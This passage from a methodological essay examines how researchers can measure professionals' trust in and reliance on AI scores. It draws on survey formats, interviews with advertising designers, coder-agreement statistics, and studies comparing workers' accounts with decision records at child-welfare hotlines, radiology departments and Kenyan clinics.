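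Errors of this kind could explain much of Nguyen and Goto's result. If about 90 per cent of the students had never cheated, a false positive rate of 15 or 16 per cent among them would produce the whole 14-point gap. But when Nguyen and Goto asked about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in future, the list gave 21.6 per cent and the direct question 22.5 per cent. Confusion about counting should have inflated both list estimates. The students may instead have been more willing to admit a plan than an offence the university could punish. With standard errors of nearly 7 points, though, it is hard to be confident about either explanation.

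Another format, the randomised response technique, did no better. Each person privately flips a coin, answers the sensitive question truthfully if it lands on heads, and says "yes" whatever the truth if it lands on tails. Out of 100 people, about 50 will get heads. If 20 people say "no", they must all be among those 50, so the other 30, or 60 per cent, have done the thing in question. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the results varied widely and were often poor where researchers could check them. Some versions produced negative estimates because people did not follow the instructions.

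People may understand the instructions and still not trust the method. In experiments by Elisabeth Coutts and Ben Jann, over 79 per cent of participants said they had completely understood the randomised response procedure, but fewer than 23 per cent trusted it to keep their answers anonymous. An elaborate precaution can also make a question seem more dangerous than people had thought. For example, a loan officer who has never worried about skipping a file may start to worry when her employer asks her to flip a coin before answering.

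Bursztyn and colleagues recommend choosing a format according to what respondents fear. List experiments and randomised response may help people who fear punishment or disapproval from others, but they cannot help people who do not want to admit something to themselves, who must still decide whether the statement is true. An ordinary anonymous web survey sometimes reduces false answers without adding statements for people to count. In a Norwegian election study, 2.8 per cent of people falsely claimed to have voted when they answered online, against 4.2 per cent by telephone.

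### When being watched changes the decision

All these formats aim to improve what people report. But people's concern about how others will see them can also change how much they rely on AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market. They categorised images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation, and knew that an HR specialist's evaluation would help decide who was offered better-paid work.

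The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. Workers knew what the specialist could see about them. Those whose reliance was private switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases, compared with 26.2 per cent for those whose reliance was visible. Accuracy was also lower when reliance was visible, at 76.4 per cent compared with 79.1 per cent. These workers accepted less advice but were no better at choosing when to accept it.

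This happened although Almog had told the workers that the specialist would judge them only on their likely accuracy in the same task with the same AI. Telling some of them that the specialist knew about their good record did not help. The workers seem to have worried about appearing to lack confidence in their own judgment. Almog let them choose a quality to be praised for on their public profile, and the share who chose confidence in their judgment more than doubled when the profile would also show how much they had used the AI.

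Their worry was justified. Almog later rehired some of the workers to rate others, and paid them according to the accuracy of a worker they were likely to have rated highly. They still gave people lower ratings for using the AI. Accepting three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people used AI recommendations less when others could see them do so, even when no money or reputation was at stake.

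If a bank monitors its loan officers, even a perfectly accurate record of their decisions may therefore understate how much they would rely on the score in private. A list experiment would not correct this, because officers who avoided the AI's advice while their manager was watching could truthfully report that they had avoided it. The effect could be different for the advertising designers, who had less freedom to show independence because they needed a winning score.

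### What carries over to interviews

An interviewer can ask a peer question, such as "How do other designers here use the score?" As in a survey, the answer is ambiguous because the designer may be describing her colleagues, herself or a rumour. But the interviewer can ask how she knows. If she saw a colleague abandon a good layout because it scored lower than another, she is reporting a specific event, which is more useful than an estimate of what most people do.

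A list experiment protects respondents by combining the answers of many people, whereas an interviewer hears each answer separately, even when the questions are indirect. Evidence that list experiments reduce social desirability bias is therefore not evidence that indirect interviews do. Ogawa and colleagues could not have used a list experiment with their 12 designers, because the standard error would have been about 58 percentage points.

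Interviewees have to rely on the researcher's promise of confidentiality instead, which is enough for some people. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, including eight whose employers banned generative AI. Some of these eight said they used it secretly, and three participants described using it on personal laptops. The computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* were similarly open about what they hid from their instructors. People will sometimes admit things that could get them into trouble, but there is no way to tell how many others kept quiet.

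An interview has an advantage over a list experiment if the worry is how respondents will react to the word "trust", rather than the risk they take in admitting something, because an interviewer can avoid the word. A list experiment conceals which respondents agree with a statement, but the statement itself has to be explicit, as in "I trust the credit score".

Miscounting is not a problem in an interview, and an interviewer can usually tell when someone has misunderstood a question. But an indirect question is still worth asking only if it removes more error than it introduces. A researcher planning a list experiment can estimate the random error in advance from the number of people and the spread of their counts, but there is no formula for how often a researcher will mistake a designer's complaint about her workload for distrust of the score.

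## What indirect interviewing costs

When a researcher asks a designer how she feels about an AI score, rather than whether she trusts it, the analyst has to decide from the transcript which of her remarks are about trust. The designer would have decided for herself what "trust" means if the question had used the word.

Ogawa and colleagues describe a designer called P2 as someone who trusts the AI to judge effectiveness and leaves the look of a design to people. P2 never mentions trust in the published remarks. P2 said that the AI saves time spent "torn between options" and can raise quality to some extent, but that visual quality depends on the designer's skill. Someone who trusted the score could say this, but so could someone who was only describing how the company divides the work, since a design needs a winning score and the designer decides how it looks. P2 may have said more in passages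 that the researchers did not print, but readers have to rely on the analysts' interpretation.

### Three readings of one remark

Another designer, P9, said a design was "just good enough" as long as it beat the baseline (the benchmark's score). P9 could have been expressing trust, obeying a rule or running out of time. The table gives a follow-up question to help test each reading.

| Reading | What P9 would mean | Follow-up question | Answer that would support it |
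|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | A design that wins will probably do well | "When a design only just wins, how do you expect it to perform?" | "Better than the old one, usually" |
| Obedience to a rule | The company asks for a win and nothing more | "If the rule ended tomorrow, would you still check that a design had won?" | "No, I'd send the one I liked best" |
| Lack of time | A better design is possible, but the next job is waiting | "What would you have done with another hour?" | "Kept working on it" |

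The question about performance is only about what P9 expects, which is close to trust as Lee and See define it. To answer the other two, P9 has to imagine working without the rule or the deadline. How a designer would spend the extra hour is also evidence about trust, because one who would use it to raise the score presumably believes that higher scores are better, while one who would work on the lettering may not.

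P9's explanation does not fit neatly into any row, because it combined the rule with a loss of trust in high scores. An analyst who had only the words "good enough" and took them as a sign of trust would have missed this. P3 blamed lack of time but added that a winning score guarantees some effectiveness, so haste and a degree of trust went together. Follow-up questions will not always narrow the possible explanations to one, but they can show which reason would change the designer's behaviour if it disappeared.

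### What the analyst can no longer tell

Indirect interviews make it hard to compare people. Ogawa and colleagues' interviews were unstructured, so each followed its own course. P6 talked about the AI's objectivity and P11 about how advertisements performed after publication, and we can't tell from their remarks which of them trusts the score more. It would be harder still to compare either of them with the Swedish healthcare professionals Steerling and colleagues interviewed. Ratings from 1 to 7 may not be comparable either, because two people who choose 5 may mean different things by trust. A researcher who needs comparisons could put the same case to everyone, for instance by showing each designer two layouts, with the higher score on the uglier one, and asking which she would submit and why.

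Indirect interviewing can also leave readers unsure why a participant is not quoted on trust. Ogawa and colleagues quote only one remark by P4, that losing repeatedly was stressful. Perhaps P4 never thinks about the score in terms of trust, or the conversation never reached the subject, or P4 discussed it and the researchers chose other quotations. The first possibility would be worth knowing about, because a trust questionnaire would then have produced an opinion that P4 did not hold. But a researcher cannot claim this without having asked. A simple remedy is to ask everyone, "Would you say that you trust the score, or is that the wrong word?" at the end of the interview, when the question cannot influence the earlier answers.

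A study like this also cannot estimate how common a view is. The company had about 200 employees, and its operations manager chose the 12 designers for variety. Even if they were a random sample and six of them clearly trusted the score, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole company would run from about 21 to 79 per cent. Crabtree (2026), in *Author's response to commentaries on H is for Human*, argues that researchers can generalise without a large, well-drawn sample, even from a single case. This is true of some conclusions. P5 distrusted the score completely and still found it useful, which shows that distrust does not always prevent use, but an employer cannot tell from this how many designers are like P5.

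Questions about feelings and questions about use can easily get mixed in conversation, which makes trust harder to distinguish from reliance. Translating two Japanese words that speakers often use interchangeably made this worse, and Ogawa and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost nuances. If a translator writes "trust" because the speaker seems to be describing an attitude, it would be circular to use the English quotation as evidence that the speaker separates attitudes from behaviour. The researchers also used ChatGPT and DeepL to help with translation, but do not say whether this included the quotations. A Japanese questionnaire would have had the same difficulty, and a respondent who ticked a box could not have explained what she meant. Still, printing the original remarks beside the English would have let bilingual readers judge for themselves.

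Perhaps the most serious drawback of indirect interviewing is that analysts may read the topic they are studying into the answers. Ogawa and colleagues reported the designers' wish for explanations of the score as a finding on trust and reliance, and later listed trust as one of the reasons for that wish. But the four designers they quote on the subject gave other reasons. P7 and P9 wanted to improve their designs, P10 disliked revising by trial and error, and P5 found unexplained rejections stressful and missed the chance to develop as a designer.

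The researchers did broaden their idea of trust in response to the interviews, to include trust in the AI's impartiality. But it is easier to revise an idea of trust than to notice that a remark is not about trust at all. A direct question at least gives respondents a chance to say that they are not talking about trust.

### Who is listening

Ogawa and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. Most of them, including both interviewers, worked for the parent company, which developed the score. The operations manager put forward the candidates, the interviews counted as part of their work, and nobody declined. The researchers told the designers that taking part was voluntary, kept the recordings to themselves, and asked managers not to use anything from the study in evaluations or try to work out who had said what.

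This pressure comes from who is listening, so indirect wording does not remove it. When the interviewer works for the company that built the score, "How do you feel about the score?" is about as delicate as "Do you trust it?" A designer who wants to seem cooperative can praise the score's objectivity, and one who is worried about her job can say that she always follows the rule. Indirect wording may even make it harder for her to protect herself, because she cannot tell which casual remark an analyst will treat as evidence of distrust.

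Hiding someone's identity is also difficult in so small a group. The researchers published no table of personal details, but they describe P5, who expressed complete distrust, as having worked for the company since before it adopted the system more than four years earlier. The 12 designers had worked there for between two and six years, with an average of 2.75, so at most three of them could have been there that long. The manager who selected them could probably have guessed which one was P5. The designers' protection therefore depended largely on the managers keeping their promise not to try to identify anyone.

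Ogawa and colleagues think that these circumstances may have discouraged criticism. If so, the critical remarks are more credible than the favourable ones, because a designer had little to gain from telling the developer's staff that she distrusted their AI. P5's complaint about the exploding Earth is therefore good evidence. P6's praise of the AI's objectivity is less credible, although P6 did give a specific reason for it, that it is difficult to design for people unlike oneself.

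Ogawa and colleagues point out that the designers who disliked the score most may also have left the company before the study. Every designer in the study had at least two years' service, so anyone who left sooner could not have been included. Suppose 100 designers join and 40 of them distrust the score. If half of those 40 and a tenth of the others leave within two years, 74 remain, of whom 20 distrust it. The share who distrust the score has fallen from 40 to 27 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Interviewing former employees would help with this, but rewording the questions would not.

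### Agreement between coders

When the danger is that one analyst will see trust everywhere, a common remedy is to have two people label the same passages independently and measure how far they agree. Suppose two researchers read 50 remarks and decide whether each expresses trust. Each of them labels 30 as trust, and they make the same decision about 40 of the 50, or 80 per cent. But two people who each applied the label to 60 per cent of remarks at random would agree on about 52 per cent of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Cohen's kappa, a widely used statistic, allows for this:

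κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

Whether 0.58 is good enough depends partly on convention. According to *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019), 0.58 is "moderate" on one popular scale, although its creators called the scale's divisions "clearly arbitrary". Klaus Krippendorff, who developed a similar statistic, asks for at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

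Few researchers in the field report agreement statistics. McDonald and colleagues examined 251 qualitative papers from two computing conferences and found these statistics in 32, including 16 of the 179 that used interviews. They think agreement is worth measuring when several people divide up the material, when they are looking for concepts chosen in advance, or when the findings depend on counts. Measuring it can also help keep researchers' expectations from biasing the labels. They consider it unsuitable when labels are just a step towards broader themes, and potentially harmful when it suppresses unusual perspectives. By this advice, Ogawa and colleagues had some reason to check agreement on trust, since they were interested in trust from the start and most of them worked for the developer. But they developed their labels from the transcripts, which is a reason not to check.

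*Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) argues that checking agreement between coders can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. For indirect interviews, the coders' shared written rules, or codebook, may be more useful than the agreement statistic. A codebook could specify that a remark counts as trust only if the speaker expects the score to predict how an advertisement will perform, not if she merely follows the score. Readers could then see how the analysts, rather than the respondents, defined trust, and could disagree with that definition.

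In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke reject measures of agreement between coders for the approach they call reflexive thematic analysis. Researchers using this approach have no fixed codebook and develop themes gradually by interpreting the material. Their own perspective is a resource, so another person would not be expected to reach the same result. Braun and Clarke therefore call trying to prove that the coding is reliable and unbiased "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless". They accept that other kinds of thematic analysis use codebooks and that some of them measure agreement, but they object to researchers combining the approaches without explaining why.

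Ogawa and colleagues cite Braun and Clarke's original 2006 guide and describe their analysis as reflexive. But they revised their themes until every author agreed, and stopped recruiting at saturation, the point when they judged that no new ideas were emerging. Braun and Clarke complain that researchers wrongly credit them with recommending both saturation and consensus coding, in which researchers agree on the label for every passage. Agreeing on themes is not quite the same, but Ogawa and colleagues do not explain how seeking agreement fits with a reflexive approach.

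Braun and Clarke also distinguish a theme, an idea that several people share, from a topic, something they all discuss. By this standard, Ogawa and colleagues' heading about optimistic and pessimistic views of uncertainty describes a topic, because the designers grouped under it disagree. When a study lists trust as a theme, its participants may not have trusted the system.

Neither approach could settle what P9 meant by "good enough". Two coders using the same codebook could both label the remark as trust and both be wrong, because the remark doesn't contain the information they need. A reflexive analyst could fully disclose her links to the developer and still misread it. Somebody has to ask P9 another question. Coders can help show where such questions are needed, because the remarks they disagree on are often ambiguous. McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers consider publishing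 the material that caused disagreement, which would be more useful here than a single kappa value.

Discussion between coders can also help, depending on how they conduct it. In *Different Researchers, Different Results?*, Ortloff, Fassl and colleagues (2023) had 65 students and seven researchers analyse different parts of a set of short survey answers and longer interviews about computer security advice. Their results suggest that interaction between coders helps more with complex material such as the interviews. But in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, Halpin (2025) warns that coders can agree because of rank or bargaining. In one of Halpin's projects, a medical illustrator often deferred to a senior researcher. In a second project, coders gave way on one passage to win support on another. Halpin recommends comparing labels anonymously before any discussion and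 appointing someone to argue against the dominant interpretation. In the advertising study, the only author who worked at a university could have coded the remarks about trust before hearing what the developer's employees thought of them.

Crabtree rejects both sides of this dispute. *H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research* (2024), the article that began the exchange, objects to reviewers who demand agreement scores, and Crabtree is equally dismissive of statements in which researchers reflect on their own standpoint. Crabtree thinks findings should be plain to see in the quoted material. *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026) adds that anyone with a command of ordinary language can check this without special training. The test works well on the advertising study, where anyone can see that P5 distrusted the score and that the designers who asked for explanations did not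 say they wanted them in order to trust it.

But readers can apply the test only to the quotations that researchers choose to print, and Ogawa and colleagues withheld remarks that might have been confidential or identified someone. A remark can also seem clearer than it is. Many readers would think they understood "good enough" until they saw the rival explanations. Crabtree advises reviewers not to look for ways to doubt a finding that seems evident, but allows doubt when the circumstances warrant it. Mandated use warrants doubt because the employer's rule could always explain what people do with the score.

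### Showing people the interpretation

A researcher can also go back to the people she interviewed and ask whether she has understood them (participant checking, or member checking). This suits indirect interviews because it gives respondents back some control over what "trust" means. She could write to P9: "You said that beating the baseline was good enough. We took this to mean that you trust high scores less than you used to. Is that right?" Mentioning trust by then cannot influence the interview answers, because the interview is over.

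In *Member checking*, Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016) tried a version of this after interviewing 63 people with melanoma about how they had come to seek help. They sent 50 of them a four-page summary of the findings, with quotations and space for comments. The other 13 had died, were too ill or had no confirmed address. Twenty-eight people replied. Most agreed with the statements, and some added useful details. One patient disagreed with a statement about symptoms not seeming serious enough, and wrote that the rushed atmosphere at the doctor's surgery had been a deterrent.

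Agreement of this kind only modestly supports an interpretation. Fewer than half of the original 63 replied, and those who did not may have disagreed or lost interest. Birt and colleagues note that patients may accept whatever researchers say, much as they accept a doctor's advice, and that it can be hard to contradict a researcher face to face. Asking participants to check a summary of everyone's answers also shows only whether the findings sound familiar, not whether the analyst understood a particular remark. Disagreement is ambiguous too, because people's opinions change, and *Reconceptualizing the Member Check Interview* argues that researchers should not expect them to stay the same. P9's trust in the score had already changed once, so P9 might reject an accurate account of the interview because it no longer felt true.

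Checking interpretations with participants is more delicate when their employer requires them to use the system. A designer who complains about a score in conversation may be alarmed to see "distrusts the system" written beside her remarks, and may soften or withdraw them. Birt and colleagues point out that participants can use a check to veto quotations that would identify them in a small setting. P5 might have welcomed that opportunity, but the study could have lost its clearest evidence of distrust. Ogawa and colleagues report going back to managers to verify facts and get help with interpretation, but they report no such check with the designers. The managers could explain the company's rules but not what P9 meant by "good enough".

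### Consent when the aim is unstated

An interviewer can avoid the word "trust" in the questions without concealing that the study is about trust, by announcing the subject at the start and then asking only about the designer's work. But the designer would then probably answer with trust in mind, which the indirect questions are meant to prevent. The interviewer could instead say only that the study is about working with the score. Ogawa and colleagues explained the purpose of their research to each designer, obtained consent and had the approval of an ethics board, but they do not say whether the explanation mentioned trust.

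A general description of the study is accurate, the questions are ordinary ones about work, and the designer can refuse to answer any of them, but consent should also let her judge the risks. She might be happy to describe her working day but not want a publication to present her as someone who distrusts a system her employer requires. If she doesn't know that the researchers are studying trust, she can't weigh that risk while she is speaking.

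A reasonable compromise is to describe the study in general terms beforehand, name the construct at the end, and let participants withdraw remarks before the analysis begins. The interviewer can do this when asking the final direct question about trust, so it need not take much longer. Researchers should also report what participants knew. McDonald and colleagues found that papers often justify choices such as deceiving participants or leaving terms undefined, and researchers should likewise explain why they withheld the subject of a study.

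A chance to withdraw is useful only if people feel free to take it. All the designers the manager proposed agreed to take part, perhaps because they were interested or because it is awkward to refuse a request made through a manager. They should therefore be able to withdraw by contacting the researchers directly, without the manager finding out.

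## Checking what professionals say against what they do

Another question might establish what P9 meant by "good enough", but not whether P9 really stops at the first winning design. To find that out, researchers have to watch people work or examine records of their decisions, and few do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that 57 measured trust and that 41 of those relied mainly on self-report. Even a study that combines methods may not include behaviour. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, for example, combines a survey with interviews, both of which rely on self-report.

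### A child-welfare hotline

The best-documented comparison of workers' accounts with records of what they did comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners at its child-welfare hotline take reports of possible abuse or neglect and recommend whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, the hotline has had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of events such as a child's removal from home. The highest-risk cases carry a "mandatory screen-in" label, but a supervisor can approve closing them without an investigation.

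De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how staff responded when a software fault gave the model some incorrect inputs and it sometimes showed them the wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in real abuse cases. Across 11,802 referrals, staff chose to investigate 66 per cent of the cases that carried the mandatory label, but 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those where the score was too low and about 30 per cent of the rest.

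These decisions seem to have been sensible. Caseworkers who visited families in that middle range offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, and to 15 per cent of the others. The caseworkers do not see the score, so it could not have swayed them directly. However, a score counts as "wrong" here only if the model would have given a different one with the right inputs, so a correctly calculated score could still be misleading about a particular child.

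The records could not show how staff noticed the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that staff compared the score with the call and the county's files, which they could still consult. The researchers also warned against treating agreement with the score as trust. A screener might trust the tool's estimate of long-term risk and still see no need to investigate, perhaps because a colleague had just done so.

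For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine hotline screeners and four supervisors. They also watched all but two of them work, asking them to think aloud as they made decisions. They observed 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation that involved the score, and 14 decisions by supervisors. These observations were too few to estimate how often anything happens, but they revealed reasons for some decisions. One screener described a high score that seemed to come mainly from a father's records. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. This supports De-Arteaga and colleagues' explanation.

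The interviews also revealed that some staff agreed with high scores against their own judgment to avoid criticism, a motive that didn't appear in the records. Staff knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode the mandatory label. According to an Associated Press report on the Pulitzer Center's website, workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. The other two-thirds must include some of this reluctant agreement, as well as cases where staff would have made the same decision without a score.

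Staff could also influence the score before agreeing with it. One participant avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them, for fear of raising the score unfairly. A log would record that this participant accepted a low score, but not that they had helped produce it.

Observation also corrected what people said in interviews. A screener called C1 said that the score had never changed their recommendations, but the researchers watched C1 switch from closing a case to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," C1 explained, although the score was below the mandatory level. We would think that the score had no influence on C1 if we had only the interview, and that C1 agreed with the score if we had only the final decision. Together, they suggest that C1 gave in to pressure beyond the written rule. This was a single decision, though, and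 C1 may have been more anxious to comply because a researcher was watching.

Records are better than a few days of observation for comparing groups of staff. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. But the records cannot show whether the less experienced workers trusted the scores more, had less confidence in themselves or were more afraid to override the scores.

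### Three radiology departments

A record of who opens an AI system's output can be equally ambiguous. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month study of 40 radiologists in three radiology departments of an American hospital, with more than 500 hours of observation and 33 interviews. Each department had a different AI tool, one for diagnosing lung cancer, one for diagnosing breast cancer and one for assessing children's bone development. The radiologists formed an opinion before opening the AI's result.

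Only the lung specialists regularly took the AI results into account, but specialists in all three departments opened them, so their use of AI would have looked the same in a log of clicks. When the tool marked something the lung specialists had not, they zoomed in, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One examined three such marks, accepted two and rejected the third. The breast specialists usually gave unexpected marks a quick look and dismissed them. One said of the tool, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

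The interviews would have been misleading without the observations. A lung specialist asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?", yet her department made the most use of AI. She had just said that radiologists remain responsible for the diagnosis, so she was probably explaining why she checked its results. The bone specialists were enthusiastic about their tool but did not investigate its results as the lung specialists did.

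Comparing diagnoses before and after the AI's result would have revealed only some of this. A lung specialist who rejected two marks after examining them carefully would have left the same record as a breast specialist who rejected two after barely looking. The usual formulas for reliance would give both the same score. Lebovitz and colleagues could distinguish the two specialists because they watched them work, but they could not say whose diagnoses were better without long-term information about patients.

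### Newer studies

Researchers have since found ways to capture people's reasons as they make decisions. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child-welfare workers discuss each report of maltreatment and decide whether to investigate. In a trial, the county randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score after their initial discussion. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings from the tool's early days, covering 207 reports.

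The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. This fits what one worker said in a meeting: "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." They also found no significant relation between higher scores and more investigations, but their estimate is so imprecise that a score ten points higher could nearly double the odds of an investigation or cut them by more than half. The transcripts are better evidence because they show what a team had decided before it saw the score.

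They also show how easily an interviewer could mistake workers' later justifications for their original reasons. When a score contradicted a team's decision, members said that the tool gave too much weight to old records or had too little information about the family. They made no such criticisms of scores that matched their decisions. An interviewer who later heard these complaints might conclude that workers rejected the score because they distrusted it, when they had disagreed with it before they began to find fault. However, the workers knew that researchers were recording them, and this may have affected what they said.

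Two studies in Kenya examined a system that let clinicians at 16 clinics press a button to send a patient's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and receive written advice. In one of them, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review the records of 1,469 visits from mid-2024. In 62 per cent, the clinician had changed nothing in response to the advice. The reviewers considered the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits and judged that clinicians had fully or partly adopted it in 67 of these, though no patient came to harm as a result. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its error rate is a poor guide to current systems. But clinicians often ignored the advice and still accepted more than half of the potentially harmful advice, which shows that a single overall rate of reliance can mislead.

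The clinicians did not use the tool in about 53 per cent of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, which combined usage records with clinicians' accounts, found that some skipped it because they felt confident treating the patient's complaint, so non-use does not necessarily indicate distrust. Clinicians' accounts are also useful because notes are an imperfect record of care. A clinician can follow advice without writing it down, or tidy up the notes without treating the patient differently.

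Professionals' accounts of their work can differ from the records of it without either being wrong. *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of programmers who use AI coding tools, combined a survey, interviews and logs. It treats the survey as a measure of how programmers think their work has changed overall, and the logs as a measure of what they did from moment to moment.

The main advance since the Allegheny studies is that researchers can now test a score's effect at work by experiment, without waiting for a software fault. The Colorado trial did this, and Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a field experiment with hundreds of child-protection workers. But reliance has become harder to count where systems give written advice, because somebody has to judge whether a clinician's notes reflect the advice. It is also still hard to compare what a person says with what they do. Eiermann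 and colleagues could tell speakers apart within a meeting, partly by their clothes, but could not follow them from one meeting to the next, so they could not check whether the workers who criticised the score most were also the least likely to follow it.

### When words and actions differ

If a researcher knows both whether a worker says she trusts a score and whether she followed it in a particular case, there are four possible combinations, each with several explanations. The table applies to single decisions because the same person may follow one score and override the next.

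| Says she trusts it? | Follows it? | Likely explanations | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Trust persuaded her; she had already reached the same answer; she had no choice and is being polite about the score | Her judgment before she saw the score; what she does when she is free to ignore it |
| Yes | No | She knew something the system did not; the score predicts something other than what she has to decide; she overstated her trust | Her reasons for this decision, checked against the case file; her decisions in similar cases |
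| No | Yes | A rule or fear of criticism; lack of time; the score influences her more than she realises | Her first judgment; what she would have done without the rule; whether she follows the score less when nobody counts overrides |
| No | No | Distrust made her reject it; she disagreed first and found fault afterwards; she never looked at it | Whether she opened the score; when her doubts began; whether she also criticises scores that agree with her |

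C1's decision belongs in the third row if we take C1's claim that the score had no influence to show a lack of trust. The researchers had seen C1's first judgment, so they knew that the score had changed it, and C1's explanation suggested that pressure was the reason. The Colorado teams' disagreements fit the fourth row, and their timing supports that row's second explanation. Researchers are most likely to misread the first row, because when people's words and actions match, there seems to be nothing to explain.

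With a mandatory score, almost every decision falls in the two rows where the worker follows it, so the researcher has to look for choices that the rule leaves open. At the advertising company, for example, a designer who has made two versions that both beat the benchmark can submit the one with the lower score. Suppose she has faced this choice 40 times and submitted the higher-scoring version 30 times, or 75 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 60 to 86 per cent, so she chose the higher score more often than chance would predict. Either the score influenced her beyond what the rule required, or she tends to prefer the higher-scoring version anyway. Asking her to name her favourite before she sees the scores would help to separate these explanations, but might also change what she submits.

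### A study of a mandatory score

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, recommends measuring clinicians' attitudes, their actions and the quality of their decisions, over time and in real clinics. At the advertising company, a researcher could do much of this in six steps:

1. Collect records of designers' uploads, scores and submissions for the weeks before the interviews.
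2. Begin each interview with open questions about the work, such as "How do you get from a client's instructions to a finished advertisement?"
3. Go through a recent case with the saved versions on screen, and ask, "Which would you have sent if you could have sent either?"
4. Ask directly, "Do you trust the score?", followed by "What do you mean by that?"
5. Finish with a short trust scale, such as McGrath and colleagues' three statements, and add one about being wary of the score.
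6. Link each designer's answers to her records, if she has agreed to this.

The records come first because an interview could change how a designer uses the score, and the open questions come before any mention of trust so that the word cannot influence her answers.

Discussing a case before asking the direct question gives the designer something concrete to base her answer on. It can also bias the answer, because a designer who has just recalled disagreeing with the score will probably rate it lower. The interviewer should therefore discuss two cases, the last advertisement she finished and the last one where the version she preferred wasn't the one that scored highest. A colleague can select both from the records, so that the interviewer doesn't know how often she follows the score and isn't tempted to press her about it.

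The most useful interview question may be "What do you mean by that?" A nurse in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* said, "I only trust AI 50%." She could have meant that she expects half of its answers to be wrong, or that she never acts on one without checking it. She added that she still goes through the reasoning herself, which makes the second meaning more likely.

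The scale comes last because a designer who saw it earlier might repeat its words, such as "reliable" and "confident", in her own answers. However, a rating given after an hour of discussion isn't comparable with one from a colleague who wasn't interviewed. If the company wants a department-wide average, the researcher should send the scale separately to staff who aren't being interviewed.

Kawakami and colleagues also observed people before interviewing them and used the interviews to check what they had seen, but they did not test whether a different order would change the answers. The case for observing first therefore rests mostly on reasoning. A researcher with enough participants could test part of it by giving the scale at the start to a random half of them.

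Once the answers and records are linked, some will conflict. The researcher can then ask the designer about those decisions without accusing her: "In these three cases you changed the picture after seeing the score. What happened?" She may remember a reason the log could not contain, such as a phone call from the client. She may also discover that the score affects her more than she thought, as C1 might have done.

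### What linking does to confidentiality

To link a designer's answers to her decisions, the researcher has to know which records are hers, so the interview can't be anonymous. The employer has the same records. If a study reports that one participant distrusted the score and chose the higher-scoring version in 75 per cent of cases, a manager could calculate that percentage for each designer and work out who the participant was. Replacing her name with a code would not prevent this.

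The researcher can reduce the risk by asking for everyone's records, so that the request doesn't reveal who is taking part. The list that matches codes to names should stay outside the company, and the researcher should destroy it after linking the records and finishing any follow-up conversations. Published figures should cover groups, and quotations should leave out details that would let a manager identify the case. Kawakami and colleagues described their participants only as a group and removed even the participant codes from a few sensitive quotations. With a group as small as Ogawa and colleagues' 12 designers, it may be safest not to publish any individual's decision rate.

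Participants should be able to agree to an interview without agreeing to have it linked to records of their work. Linking carries different risks, because a record can contradict what they said or show that they broke a rule. But those who refuse linking may be the people with the most to hide, so the researcher should report how many refused and whether their interviews differed from those of participants who agreed.

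Protecting participants can make findings harder to check. Eiermann and colleagues' agreement with the county forbids them to share the transcripts and requires them to destroy the data when the agreement ends, so they could publish only their analysis code and coding documents. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes an employer's own study of 11 software teams, in which a staff member interviewed colleagues without keeping audio recordings. This leaves less for a manager to obtain, but nobody can check the interviewer's notes, some of which were condensed, against what people said. Respondents also had no chance to correct the summaries. It would be better for an independent researcher to record the interviews, keep the recordings away from the employer and delete them after checking the transcripts.

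### When a direct question is enough

Most employers don't need all of this. Twelve interviews as long as Ogawa and colleagues' would take about 14 hours, plus time for transcribing them and examining logs. A direct question about trust is enough when the employer only wants to know people's attitude and they can answer anonymously, with little reason to fear the result. For example, a company that offers its designers two optional tools could ask which they trust more and leave space for them to explain.

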